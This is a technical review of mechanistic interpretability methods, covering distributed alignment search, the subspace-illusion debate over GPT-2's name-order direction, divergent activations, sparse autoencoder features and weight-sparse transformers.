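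They also compared their method with VPD. A language model saw five pieces of text, four of which activated the same part, and had to find the odd one out. On the Qwen matrix, it scored 57% for their parts and 22% for VPD's, where guessing would score 20%. With their method, removing parts to change a chosen feature was 6.7 times as specific as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

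One team ran these tests of a rival method on single matrices, whereas VPD's developers had decomposed a whole small model. Cao and colleagues also leave out VPD's requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their method's parts are easier to label and edit, but explanations of separate inputs are less certain to fit together.

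Redundancy remains a problem for all these methods. If either of two mechanisms can produce the right output, a decomposition that rewards using few parts can keep only one, much as noising can miss an input to an OR gate. Vigouroux and Sharkey say this problem is also unsolved for full decompositions and may be worse for targeted ones, which put everything unneeded into a single leftover component.

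## Experiments on distributed representations

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for separable parts in a network's weights. More research has gone into looking for them in the activations, where one concept may span many neurons and each of those neurons may also help encode other concepts.

### When a neuron is the wrong unit

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network uses them to store two facts about a sentence: whether it is a question (Q) and whether it is in the past tense (P). Training could give each fact its own neuron, but it might equally settle on

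n₁ = Q + P

n₂ = Q − P

Both neurons are now *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to more than one concept. A present-tense question has activations (1, 1), and a present-tense statement has (0, 0). If a researcher copies n₁ from the statement into the question, the activations become (0, 1). Later layers can recover Q as half the sum of the neurons and P as half the difference, so they now get Q = 0.5 and P = −0.5. The patch has halved Q and given P a value that no sentence has. Patching along the direction (1, 1) would have changed Q from 1 to 0 and left P unchanged.

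A network can also store more concepts than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*. Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one concept has strength 1, a later layer that reads along the other two directions gets −0.5 from each, and it can discard negative readings. This works well as long as the concepts are rarely present together. The toy model that compresses five numbers into two uses the same method. In the example with Q and P, rotating the axes gives each concept its own coordinate, but no rotation can give three concepts separate coordinates in two dimensions.

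Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe three hypotheses about how networks encode information. The *privileged bases hypothesis* is that individual neurons are the units of encoding. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that the units are directions, or flat subspaces made up of several directions. The *non-linear representation hypothesis* allows the units to have any shape. For example, a network might encode a number in the length of its activation vector, regardless of the vector's direction. The hypothesis a researcher adopts determines which interventions they will think of trying.

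### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a proposed unit is the right one. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening on the network and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. Every state of the algorithm must also correspond to some state of the network.

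In the strict version, *constructive* abstraction, the researcher divides the neurons into non-overlapping blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything left over. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines the matching interventions as those on complete blocks. A polysemantic neuron such as n₁ doesn't fit this scheme, because it would have to be in both the block for Q and the block for P. In the *distributed* version, the researcher therefore uses a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to rewrite each layer's activations in new coordinates, then divides those coordinates, rather than the neurons, into blocks.

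A common test case is a task with four inputs. The network must say whether the answer to "Are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "Are the last two equal?" One algorithm for this computes the two answers separately and then compares them. An *interchange intervention* takes one of these intermediate answers from a second input, the source, and inserts it into the run on the original input, the base:

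| Run of the algorithm | Input | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source | A B C C | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the source's answer about the first two | A A B C | no | no | yes |

The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, using the activations thought to hold the answer about the first two inputs. This is activation patching with a prediction about the result. The prediction is demanding because the network must output "yes" after the swap, although it outputs "no" on both inputs without it. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

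### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the new coordinates by trial and error. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of coordinates k.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply each activation vector at that layer by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
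3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA on new pairs.

If step 3 changed nothing, step 4 would return exactly the original activations, so the rotation itself does no harm. When k is 1, the whole procedure amounts to finding one direction v of length 1, and the patch is

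patched base = base + (v·source − v·base) v

The researcher has to guess k, the size of the subspace, or try several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k as well as the subspace.

In the original experiments, DAS found perfect alignments on an equality task and a lexical entailment task (whether one word's meaning implies another's). But the entailment subspace consisted of smaller parts that encoded which words were present, so the perfect alignment didn't show that the network had an indivisible variable for entailment. The equality variable could not be split in this way.

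DAS has also had some success on the name task. After layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the residual stream at the last token carries a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and this signal affects where the name movers attend. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to look for a single direction that encodes this order. Swapping the value along the direction they found between sentences with opposite name orders made the model choose the wrong name 74.8% of the time. The direction also closely matched one they derived separately from the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This match is more important evidence than the swap result because DAS wasn't trained on it.

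Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got a similar result for the residual stream, with an IIA of about 70%. They also looked for the signal in single attention heads of layer 8, but the IIA was 0% for every head. For heads 8.6 and 8.10 together, it was below 20%. They conclude that the signal is spread across all the heads in the layer.

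This conclusion is partly due to the metric. IIA counts only changes in the model's answer, and the right name's logit is normally about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's. If intervening on a head lowers this difference to 2.3, the effect is substantial, but the head still scores 0%. Head 8.6 had an effect of about that size when measured by noising, although that experiment used different corrupted prompts.

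### The subspace illusion

DAS can also find directions that change the output but play no part in the network's normal computation. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the rest of the network uses only the second. The first is 1 for some inputs and −1 for others, while the second is always 0. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*, because the second could change the output but never does.

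Now patch the activations (1, 0) using (−1, 0) as the source:

| What the researcher patches | Result | What the output reads |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The base has a projection of 1/√2 on the diagonal, and the source has −1/√2. The difference is −√2, so the patch adds −√2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, −1). The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected coordinate, but patching along the diagonal also changes the dormant coordinate. The output therefore changes with the feature, as if the network were using it, although the feature has no influence on the output in normal runs.

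An MLP layer has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, its hidden activations have 3,072 dimensions, and a matrix called the down-projection turns them into only 768 numbers for the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions are therefore disconnected. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the name task. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched again. (For the residual stream, they treated as connected only what the three name movers can read.)

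| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens that preference. The MLP direction also loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, whereas the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component is less decisive on its own, because the residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the whole stream.

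The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. What the MLP learned doesn't explain it either, since the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP layer that sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

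This may also explain why ROME could edit a fact at almost any layer. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with an intervention along a single direction. Without its disconnected part, the intervention scored below 0.001, where 1 means complete success. Using a dormant direction is fine for an edit, which is supposed to change the model, but the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

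### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a perfectly good direction will often have a disconnected part. Their main counterexample uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network copies its input, and h₃ carries the signal. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so part of h₃ is disconnected from the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching h₃ gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues find that patching only the connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8. The test would therefore reject h₃, the only direction that everyone accepts.

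The counterexample depends on the length of that vector, however. A patch along a direction needs a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues used the connected part at its shorter length. (They expected rescaling to make the failure worse.) Working out both versions, for h₃ and for the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, gives these outputs:

| Direction | Full patch | Connected part, unscaled | Connected part, rescaled to length 1 |
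|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With the proper length, h₃ passes the test, but so does the illusory direction, because their connected parts differ only in length. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test doesn't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

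Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything. They point out that an intervention could lower the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which removes half of the logit difference without changing the model's choice. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that three components that each removed half of the difference would together reverse the answer. This argument is sound for a network that distributes its computation over many components.

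Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a separate experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. DAS therefore only had to find a direction that produces the source's answer, and many directions could do that without showing how the model recalls facts.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what they mean. The patch proves that the MLP direction can steer GPT-2's output. However, the −8% for the whole layer and the success with random weights are strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this direction to track the order of names. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives further reason for caution. It sets out conditions under which linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate a hypothesised variable. In one of its examples, the gender of a sentence's subject controls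 whether the verb is singular or plural. Finding such a parasite doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the network could still encode it non-linearly.

### Maps that can match anything

Replacing the rotation in DAS with a more flexible function could help test for concepts with non-linear encodings, but Sutter and colleagues prove that the test becomes meaningless if the function's flexibility is unlimited. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce.

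The result relies mainly on two of the assumptions. Each layer must give different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost. Each layer must also have, for every possible output, some activation vector that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the base and source inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

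The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. On the name task, Sutter and colleagues used the Pythia language models and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly weighted models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task, although less well than with the random models. On the equality task, the maps reached over 80% IIA on random networks.

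Flexible maps also erased differences in scores between layers. In a trained three-layer network for the equality task, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which would normally suggest that the variable was no longer available in linear form. Non-linear maps scored nearly perfectly in all three layers.

Random networks are a better control here than for ordinary patching, since a high score on a random network must come mostly from the learned map. But every learned map stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the first of the four inputs unchanged, probably because even the non-linear maps weren't powerful enough.

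### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which started to learn the name task around training step 3,000, the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly supports this restriction. It reports no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained language model, though it mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The lack of examples is also weak evidence when most researchers search with linear tools.

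Even a linear map can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that linear maps had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, and the MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear too. Restricting the map to whole neurons would rule out both cases but also miss distributed concepts. It still wouldn't guarantee a unique answer, since two algorithms passed the swapping test in the XOR network. Sun and Toneva also note that several alignment maps can exist for the same network and algorithm.

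Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map had a low IIA. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable for their order. Researchers should therefore hold out whole categories of input, such as names or sentence templates, and not just a random sample of pairs.

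Generalisation is necessary but not enough, as the MLP direction shows. That direction worked on new names and templates because the disconnected and dormant parts were still there. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues got better evidence by checking that the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read from it. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and always testing how the network uses the direction.

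Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing how flexible an alignment map should be. They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, which, if powerful enough, can learn a task themselves instead of showing what a network encodes. Researchers never settled that debate, though one proposal was to plot a probe's accuracy against its complexity. The same plot for alignment maps, with a curve for a random network, would at least show how much the map contributes.

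### Activations that never occur naturally

In the two-coordinate example, patching produced the activations (0, −1), although the second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. An activation is *divergent* if it lies outside the range that real inputs produce.

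Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that activations diverged from natural ones under three popular methods on language models: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS.

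Divergence can be harmless. If the next layer doesn't use a direction, moving a representation along it doesn't change what the layer computes. Changing the size of a value is also harmless if later layers use only its sign. Harmful divergence activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Their example of a hidden pathway has three units that output zero whenever their input is negative. The network chooses class A if the units' total is above zero. The researcher takes inputs of class B and adds the average difference between the two classes:

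| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, type 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, type 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both types | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, type 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, type 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Patching changes the class of both inputs to A, as the researcher hoped. But for type 1 the change happens only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, so it is no evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

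Hidden pathways can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value. When this value is 0.9, the network still classifies natural A inputs as A, but it classifies the patched B of type 1 as C. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would have missed this problem, and no one can test every context.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The patched B inputs are good evidence that adding the average difference changes this network's decision, but poor evidence about how the network naturally makes that decision. The disconnected part of an MLP direction is also harmless by itself, but patching it together with a dormant part causes the subspace illusion.

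To keep patched activations close to natural ones, Grant and colleagues train DAS with an additional penalty. For each swap, they work out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards, find natural activations with those values, and average these activations. The penalty grows as the patched activations move away from this average. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties reduced divergence without lowering IIA. A modified penalty, applied only to the causally relevant subspaces, also improved accuracy on unfamiliar classes in synthetic tasks.

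The penalty applies to harmful and harmless divergence alike, and reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive. An average of natural activations can also be unnatural. For example, the average of points around a ring lies in the empty middle. A direct check is to list the units that are active after the patch but inactive on every natural input of the target class. This would have identified unit 3 in the example above.

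### Sparse autoencoder features

A rotation can't separate more concepts than there are dimensions, so it can't undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder can give each feature its own direction and have many more features than the layer has neurons. Researchers can then switch a feature off or change its strength. Unlike DAS, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a proposed algorithm, so it can suggest variables that nobody had thought of.

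For such features to be a network's basic units, the list would have to be complete, and no feature could be made of others. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that the features can fail both requirements. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method called *stitching*, and found that the smaller one was missing information. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that features from large autoencoders often broke down into combinations of features like those in a smaller one.

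The choice of autoencoder affects causal claims as well as labels. Suppose a small autoencoder has the features "red" and "car", while a larger one also has "red car". On a sentence about a red car, the small autoencoder might activate "red" and "car", and the larger one only "red car". Ablating "red" would then change the network's output with the small autoencoder but not with the larger one. The network is the same in both cases, so "the effect of the feature for red" is defined only for a particular autoencoder.

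Reconstructed activations also differ from natural ones even when nobody edits a feature, as Grant and colleagues found. A researcher who replaces the activations with an edited reconstruction therefore measures the combined effect of the edit and the reconstruction error. Subtracting only the chosen feature's contribution from the original activations avoids this, although the resulting activations can still diverge from natural ones.

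Leask and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders may still be useful if researchers choose a size that suits the task. That seems reasonable for finding candidates to test, but it is no reason to assume that a sparse autoencoder feature is a better causal unit than the alternatives. In one benchmark, these features did no better than single neurons at locating a known variable.

### How separable the parts become

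A change of basis works best when the network stores a few concepts at right angles to one another in a bottleneck. The clearest example here is the order of names in GPT-2, where one direction in the residual stream carries most of the signal even though no single head in layer 8 scores above zero.

With superposition, the separation can only be approximate. In the example with three directions in two dimensions, removing one concept changes the readings along the other two from −0.5 to 0, so changing one concept always disturbs the others. Large networks have many more dimensions, so their directions can overlap less. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream typically overlap by about 0.03, so changing one concept by 1 shifts the reading of another by about 0.03. Each shift is negligible, but the shifts could add up if a later component reads many concepts together.

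Even perfectly separate directions can interact later in the network. An MLP unit that fires only when two concepts are both present is an AND gate in any coordinates, so noising and denoising will give different results. A good basis lets a researcher change one concept at a time, but the size of the effect will still depend on the rest of the network.

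## Surveys of components as a guide to method

The best experiment depends on facts about the network, such as whether one attention head takes over when another is disabled or whether a concept lies along a single direction. Researchers would save a lot of work if they could look these facts up first. Several kinds of catalogue already describe the parts of trained networks, although nobody compiled them for this purpose.

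### What the catalogues contain

Most of what researchers know about attention heads' roles comes from studies of one behaviour at a time. Mueller and colleagues cite heads that specialise in syntax, in working out what a pronoun refers to, in tracking information over long stretches of text, and in learning from examples in the prompt. The name circuit is a detailed catalogue for a single model, but it covers only 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (18%), on one kind of sentence. Because heads are almost always polysemantic, the role a head plays on one task is probably one of several.

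Neurons are easier to count systematically. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens and found that 1–5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some switch off attention heads, for example, and others make the model's next prediction more or less certain. At least 95% of neurons were not universal, but the models may have more in common than that suggests, because two networks could encode the same concept along different directions without having any matching neurons.

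Inventories of features usually come from sparse autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Each autoencoder typically covers the activations at one place in the network and reconstructs them imperfectly. The features it finds also change with its size, so it is hard to say what fraction of a network's features any inventory contains.

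Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to catalogue single weights. For each weight, a language model wrote a short Python function to predict where in a text removing the weight would matter. The researchers then zeroed the weight everywhere except at the predicted places. A weight passed if this recovered most of the accuracy lost by zeroing it everywhere, and if keeping it only at the other places recovered little. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, 12% of the sampled weights passed on the text used to write the functions. Only 0.4% passed a stricter test on ten new texts, so a catalogue based on the first result would have been almost entirely wrong.

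### Advice that depends on the goal

Mueller and colleagues compare units of analysis by four main properties. A good unit is *sparse* (the explanation uses little of the network), *general* (it holds for many kinds of input), *selective* (it covers the behaviour in question and little else) and *faithful* to the original model. If the aim is an explanation, it also matters whether people can understand the unit.

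Whole layers are few and easy to test, but they are neither sparse nor selective. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire output with its value from another prompt, the network gives that prompt's answer. Neurons and heads are smaller, and they can't be artifacts of a search because they are already part of the network, but most of them have several functions. Directions and subspaces can be more selective and easier to understand, but researchers have to find them through training, which may pick out a concept that the network doesn't use.

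Surveying smaller components also takes more computation. Testing the output of every layer of GPT-2 small takes 12 runs per prompt pair, while testing each of the 768 numbers in each output takes 9,216. Estimating the results with gradients can reduce this to a few passes, but the estimates are less accurate.

The survey's recommendations depend on what the researcher wants to do:

| Goal | Suggested unit | Suggested search |
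|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis | directions | an unsupervised method, such as a sparse autoencoder |
| Test a hypothesis about the mechanism | subspaces of several directions | distributed alignment search, or a similar method |
| Find a place to edit | neurons, heads or whole layers | test each one in turn |

One of the survey's examples is a model that answers multiple-choice questions. To predict the model's failures, the survey recommends starting with unsupervised features. To correct particular wrong answers, it recommends searching layers or their submodules and then editing the model. To find out whether the model represents "truthfulness", it recommends training probes, or running an alignment search if there are pairs of inputs that differ only in truthfulness. The network is the same in all three cases, so its structure can't explain why the recommendations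 differ.

Network structure affects the advice at only a few points. Mueller and colleagues suggest using neurons or heads when there is reason to expect clear meanings from them, as in toy tasks, or when sparse autoencoders are likely to work badly. They also mention that other heads may compensate for an ablated one, but they don't explain how to handle this in their main recommendations. Barez and colleagues similarly describe six approaches to interpretability by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs.

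### From property to method

The experiments on feedback, patching, shared weights and directions support some advice based on structure. In the table below, "direct" means somebody tried more than one method on a network with the property, and the results differed or agreed as the row implies. "Inference" means the advice follows from theory or from related results.

| Observed property | Method | Evidence |
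|---|---|---|
| Localised parts with no backup | ablate or patch one part at a time | direct, but mainly in compiled networks |
| Redundant parts | combine noising with denoising, hold later parts fixed, and knock out whole groups | direct, in toy gates and the name circuit |
| Parts active only in some contexts | noise them in a clean run, using a corrupted prompt that removes the context | direct, for the induction heads in the name circuit |
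| Concepts encoded as directions | patch the direction, then check which parts write to it and read from it | direct, for the order of names in GPT-2 small |
| Near-linear downstream behaviour | use either noising or denoising, and add up separate effects | proof, with direct tests of noising and denoising in compiled networks; inference for trained ones |
| Reused weights | change the weight everywhere it occurs, then test unrelated prompts | mostly inference, since editing studies show only that tracing is a poor guide |
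| Loops that take time | unroll the loop, choose a step, and state whether later steps are recomputed | direct, for written reasoning |
| Loops that the network solves as an equation | change the equation itself, not one of the solver's guesses | inference |

Several of the direct tests use the same task and the same small model. The table also describes parts under particular conditions, rather than whole networks. Head 5.5, for example, fits the third row only when the corrupted prompt has no repeated name.

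A component can have several of these properties at once. Name mover heads, for example, have backups and also read a direction that encodes the order of names. A researcher who patches that direction still has to decide whether to let the backup heads respond.

A more demanding test would record a network's properties, use them to choose a method, and then check whether that method beats a standard one. None of the studies behind the table did this. The closest is the unlearning experiment in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, where knowing the planted location didn't help in choosing the better intervention.

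### The catalogue depends on the method

The table is circular. The researchers learned that head 5.5 works only in context by noising it, denoising it and comparing the results, so they had already run both of the experiments that the table is supposed to help them choose between. They found the backup heads by knocking out the name movers, which is the method listed in the table for redundant parts.

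The choice of method can also produce an apparent finding about a network. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs and asked whether a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same circuit. When they compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each model, the overlap was high. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models. The overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. It was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections instead of heads. A catalogue could therefore list the two models as sharing a circuit or not, depending on how its compiler handled ties.

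The circularity doesn't affect every row. A researcher can check for loops and reused weights by reading the network's code, before running any experiment. Correlations can suggest universal neurons and candidate directions without an intervention, so interventions can then serve as a separate test. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a 2025 study of five models, found neurons with matching activations and then ablated them, which significantly worsened the models' predictions.

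The practical way to handle redundancy and context is to use experiments that need little compute to choose which larger ones to run. Noising and denoising each head separately can suggest which groups of heads to remove together. This is still weakly circular, because the group experiments will leave out any head that both single-head tests miss, such as head 11.2.

Using a catalogue of components from another model avoids the circularity but requires the two models to work alike. On the name task, the Pythia models seem to work like one another but not like GPT-2.

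### Is the choice of variables subjective?

A more general objection is that no catalogue could settle which units to use. Causal methods estimate how variables affect one another, but researchers have to define those variables first. Suppose a researcher claims that an attention head makes a model truthful. "Truthful" could mean that the model avoids false statements, or that it reports what its activations represent as true. These are different variables, and the head might affect only one of them. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they ask whether obesity causes death, because surgery, exercise and illness can all reduce weight but have different effects on health.

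On this view, defining a variable is a subjective judgement made before any formal analysis, and more precise interventions don't remove that subjectivity. Researchers should therefore publish how they defined and labelled each variable, and people should check samples of the labels by hand.

Unsupervised methods derive the variables from the data, but this mostly moves human judgement to an earlier stage. A person still chooses the layer, the number of features and how strongly to reward sparsity, and often judges the result by whether the features look sensible. Restricting alignment maps to linear functions is a choice of the same kind.

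A better reply is that the effects of a chosen variable don't depend on anyone's judgement. For example, researchers can replace head 9.6's output with its output from another prompt and measure the logit difference. Someone might find this experiment uninteresting, but they can't reasonably dispute the number it produces. The objection is much stronger for concepts such as truthfulness, because their link to the activations is itself a hypothesis.

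Variables also differ in how well they predict new results. If a description of a network correctly predicts an unexpected failure, it has passed a test that doesn't depend on whether its labels seem natural. Prediction can rule out many bad sets of variables, though it won't always single out one, as the many explanations of the tiny XOR networks show. Checking labels by hand is useful too, but on its own it favors plausible labels, which networks with random weights can also produce.

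### Evidence from training

Training history may also provide evidence about a network's parts. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticises studies that look only at the finished model, comparing them to folk tales about how animals got their features. A part of a network might be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or be a side effect that never had a use. Either could look important in the finished model, and ablating it might cause damage only because the model has never run without it.

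In an example from her own research, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. Some models might have been stuck with a worse strategy, or they might have been learning more slowly and would catch up. These explanations couldn't be distinguished from the finished models alone. Earlier checkpoints (saved copies of a model from during training) showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it over time, although some other models moved to a better cluster.

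Later studies have followed individual components during training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appeared early and that over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads that may help determine the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. The heads emerged similarly in two Pythia models of different sizes, and the study extended the analysis to nine training runs of the smaller model, with 154 checkpoints each. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs of a small model and found very similar large-scale structure and some differences it didn't explain.

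A part that appears reliably across runs and persists is less likely to be an accident of one run, which makes it a better candidate for an experiment. This doesn't show whether the part has a backup, though timing might help answer that. For example, if a possible backup head learned its role well before the head it replaces did, it probably didn't develop to compensate for losing that head. None of these studies tested whether such clues predict the right patching method.

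Training history is also independent evidence only if researchers measure it with an independent method. Correlating neurons at each checkpoint provides new evidence, but patching heads at all 154 checkpoints repeats the same method and misses the same things each time. Saphra accepts that causal claims still require interventions, and proposes examining checkpoints to supplement them.

### Making the network fit the method

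Researchers can also train a network to suit the method they plan to use. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so simple tests on single neurons and channels should work better.

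They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other node fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar training loss. The quotation-mark circuit needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer detects a quotation mark and records whether it is single or double, and then an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

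The most convincing evidence comes from a circuit for counting nested brackets, which computes the depth of a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. Confirming an unexpected prediction like this can justify a choice of variables.

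The 16-fold difference in circuit size is harder to interpret because the search used neurons and channels as nodes in both models, and those are poor units for a dense model that stores concepts along directions. The dense model's circuits might look much smaller in better units. The comparison shows that sparse training makes the network fit this method, as intended, but it doesn't show that the dense model's mechanism is 16 times as complicated.

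Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a similar advantage for sparse models when looking at single weights. In one pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6% of the non-zero weights in the sparse model passed their strict test, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% passed.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, for both training and use. They hadn't managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. Circuits for harder tasks still contain nodes with several uses.

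Limiting the number of active neurons may be more efficient than limiting the number of weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at each token. A dense model with the same loss needed one-eighth as many neurons. A language model predicted with 87% accuracy when the sparse model's neurons would activate, compared with 61% for the dense model's neurons. Guessing would score 50%.

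The circuits were small here too. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. But removing those neurons from the full model still left "eat" with about 20% of its original probability, so other neurons could still contribute. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the 95% level, and the median size was 12.

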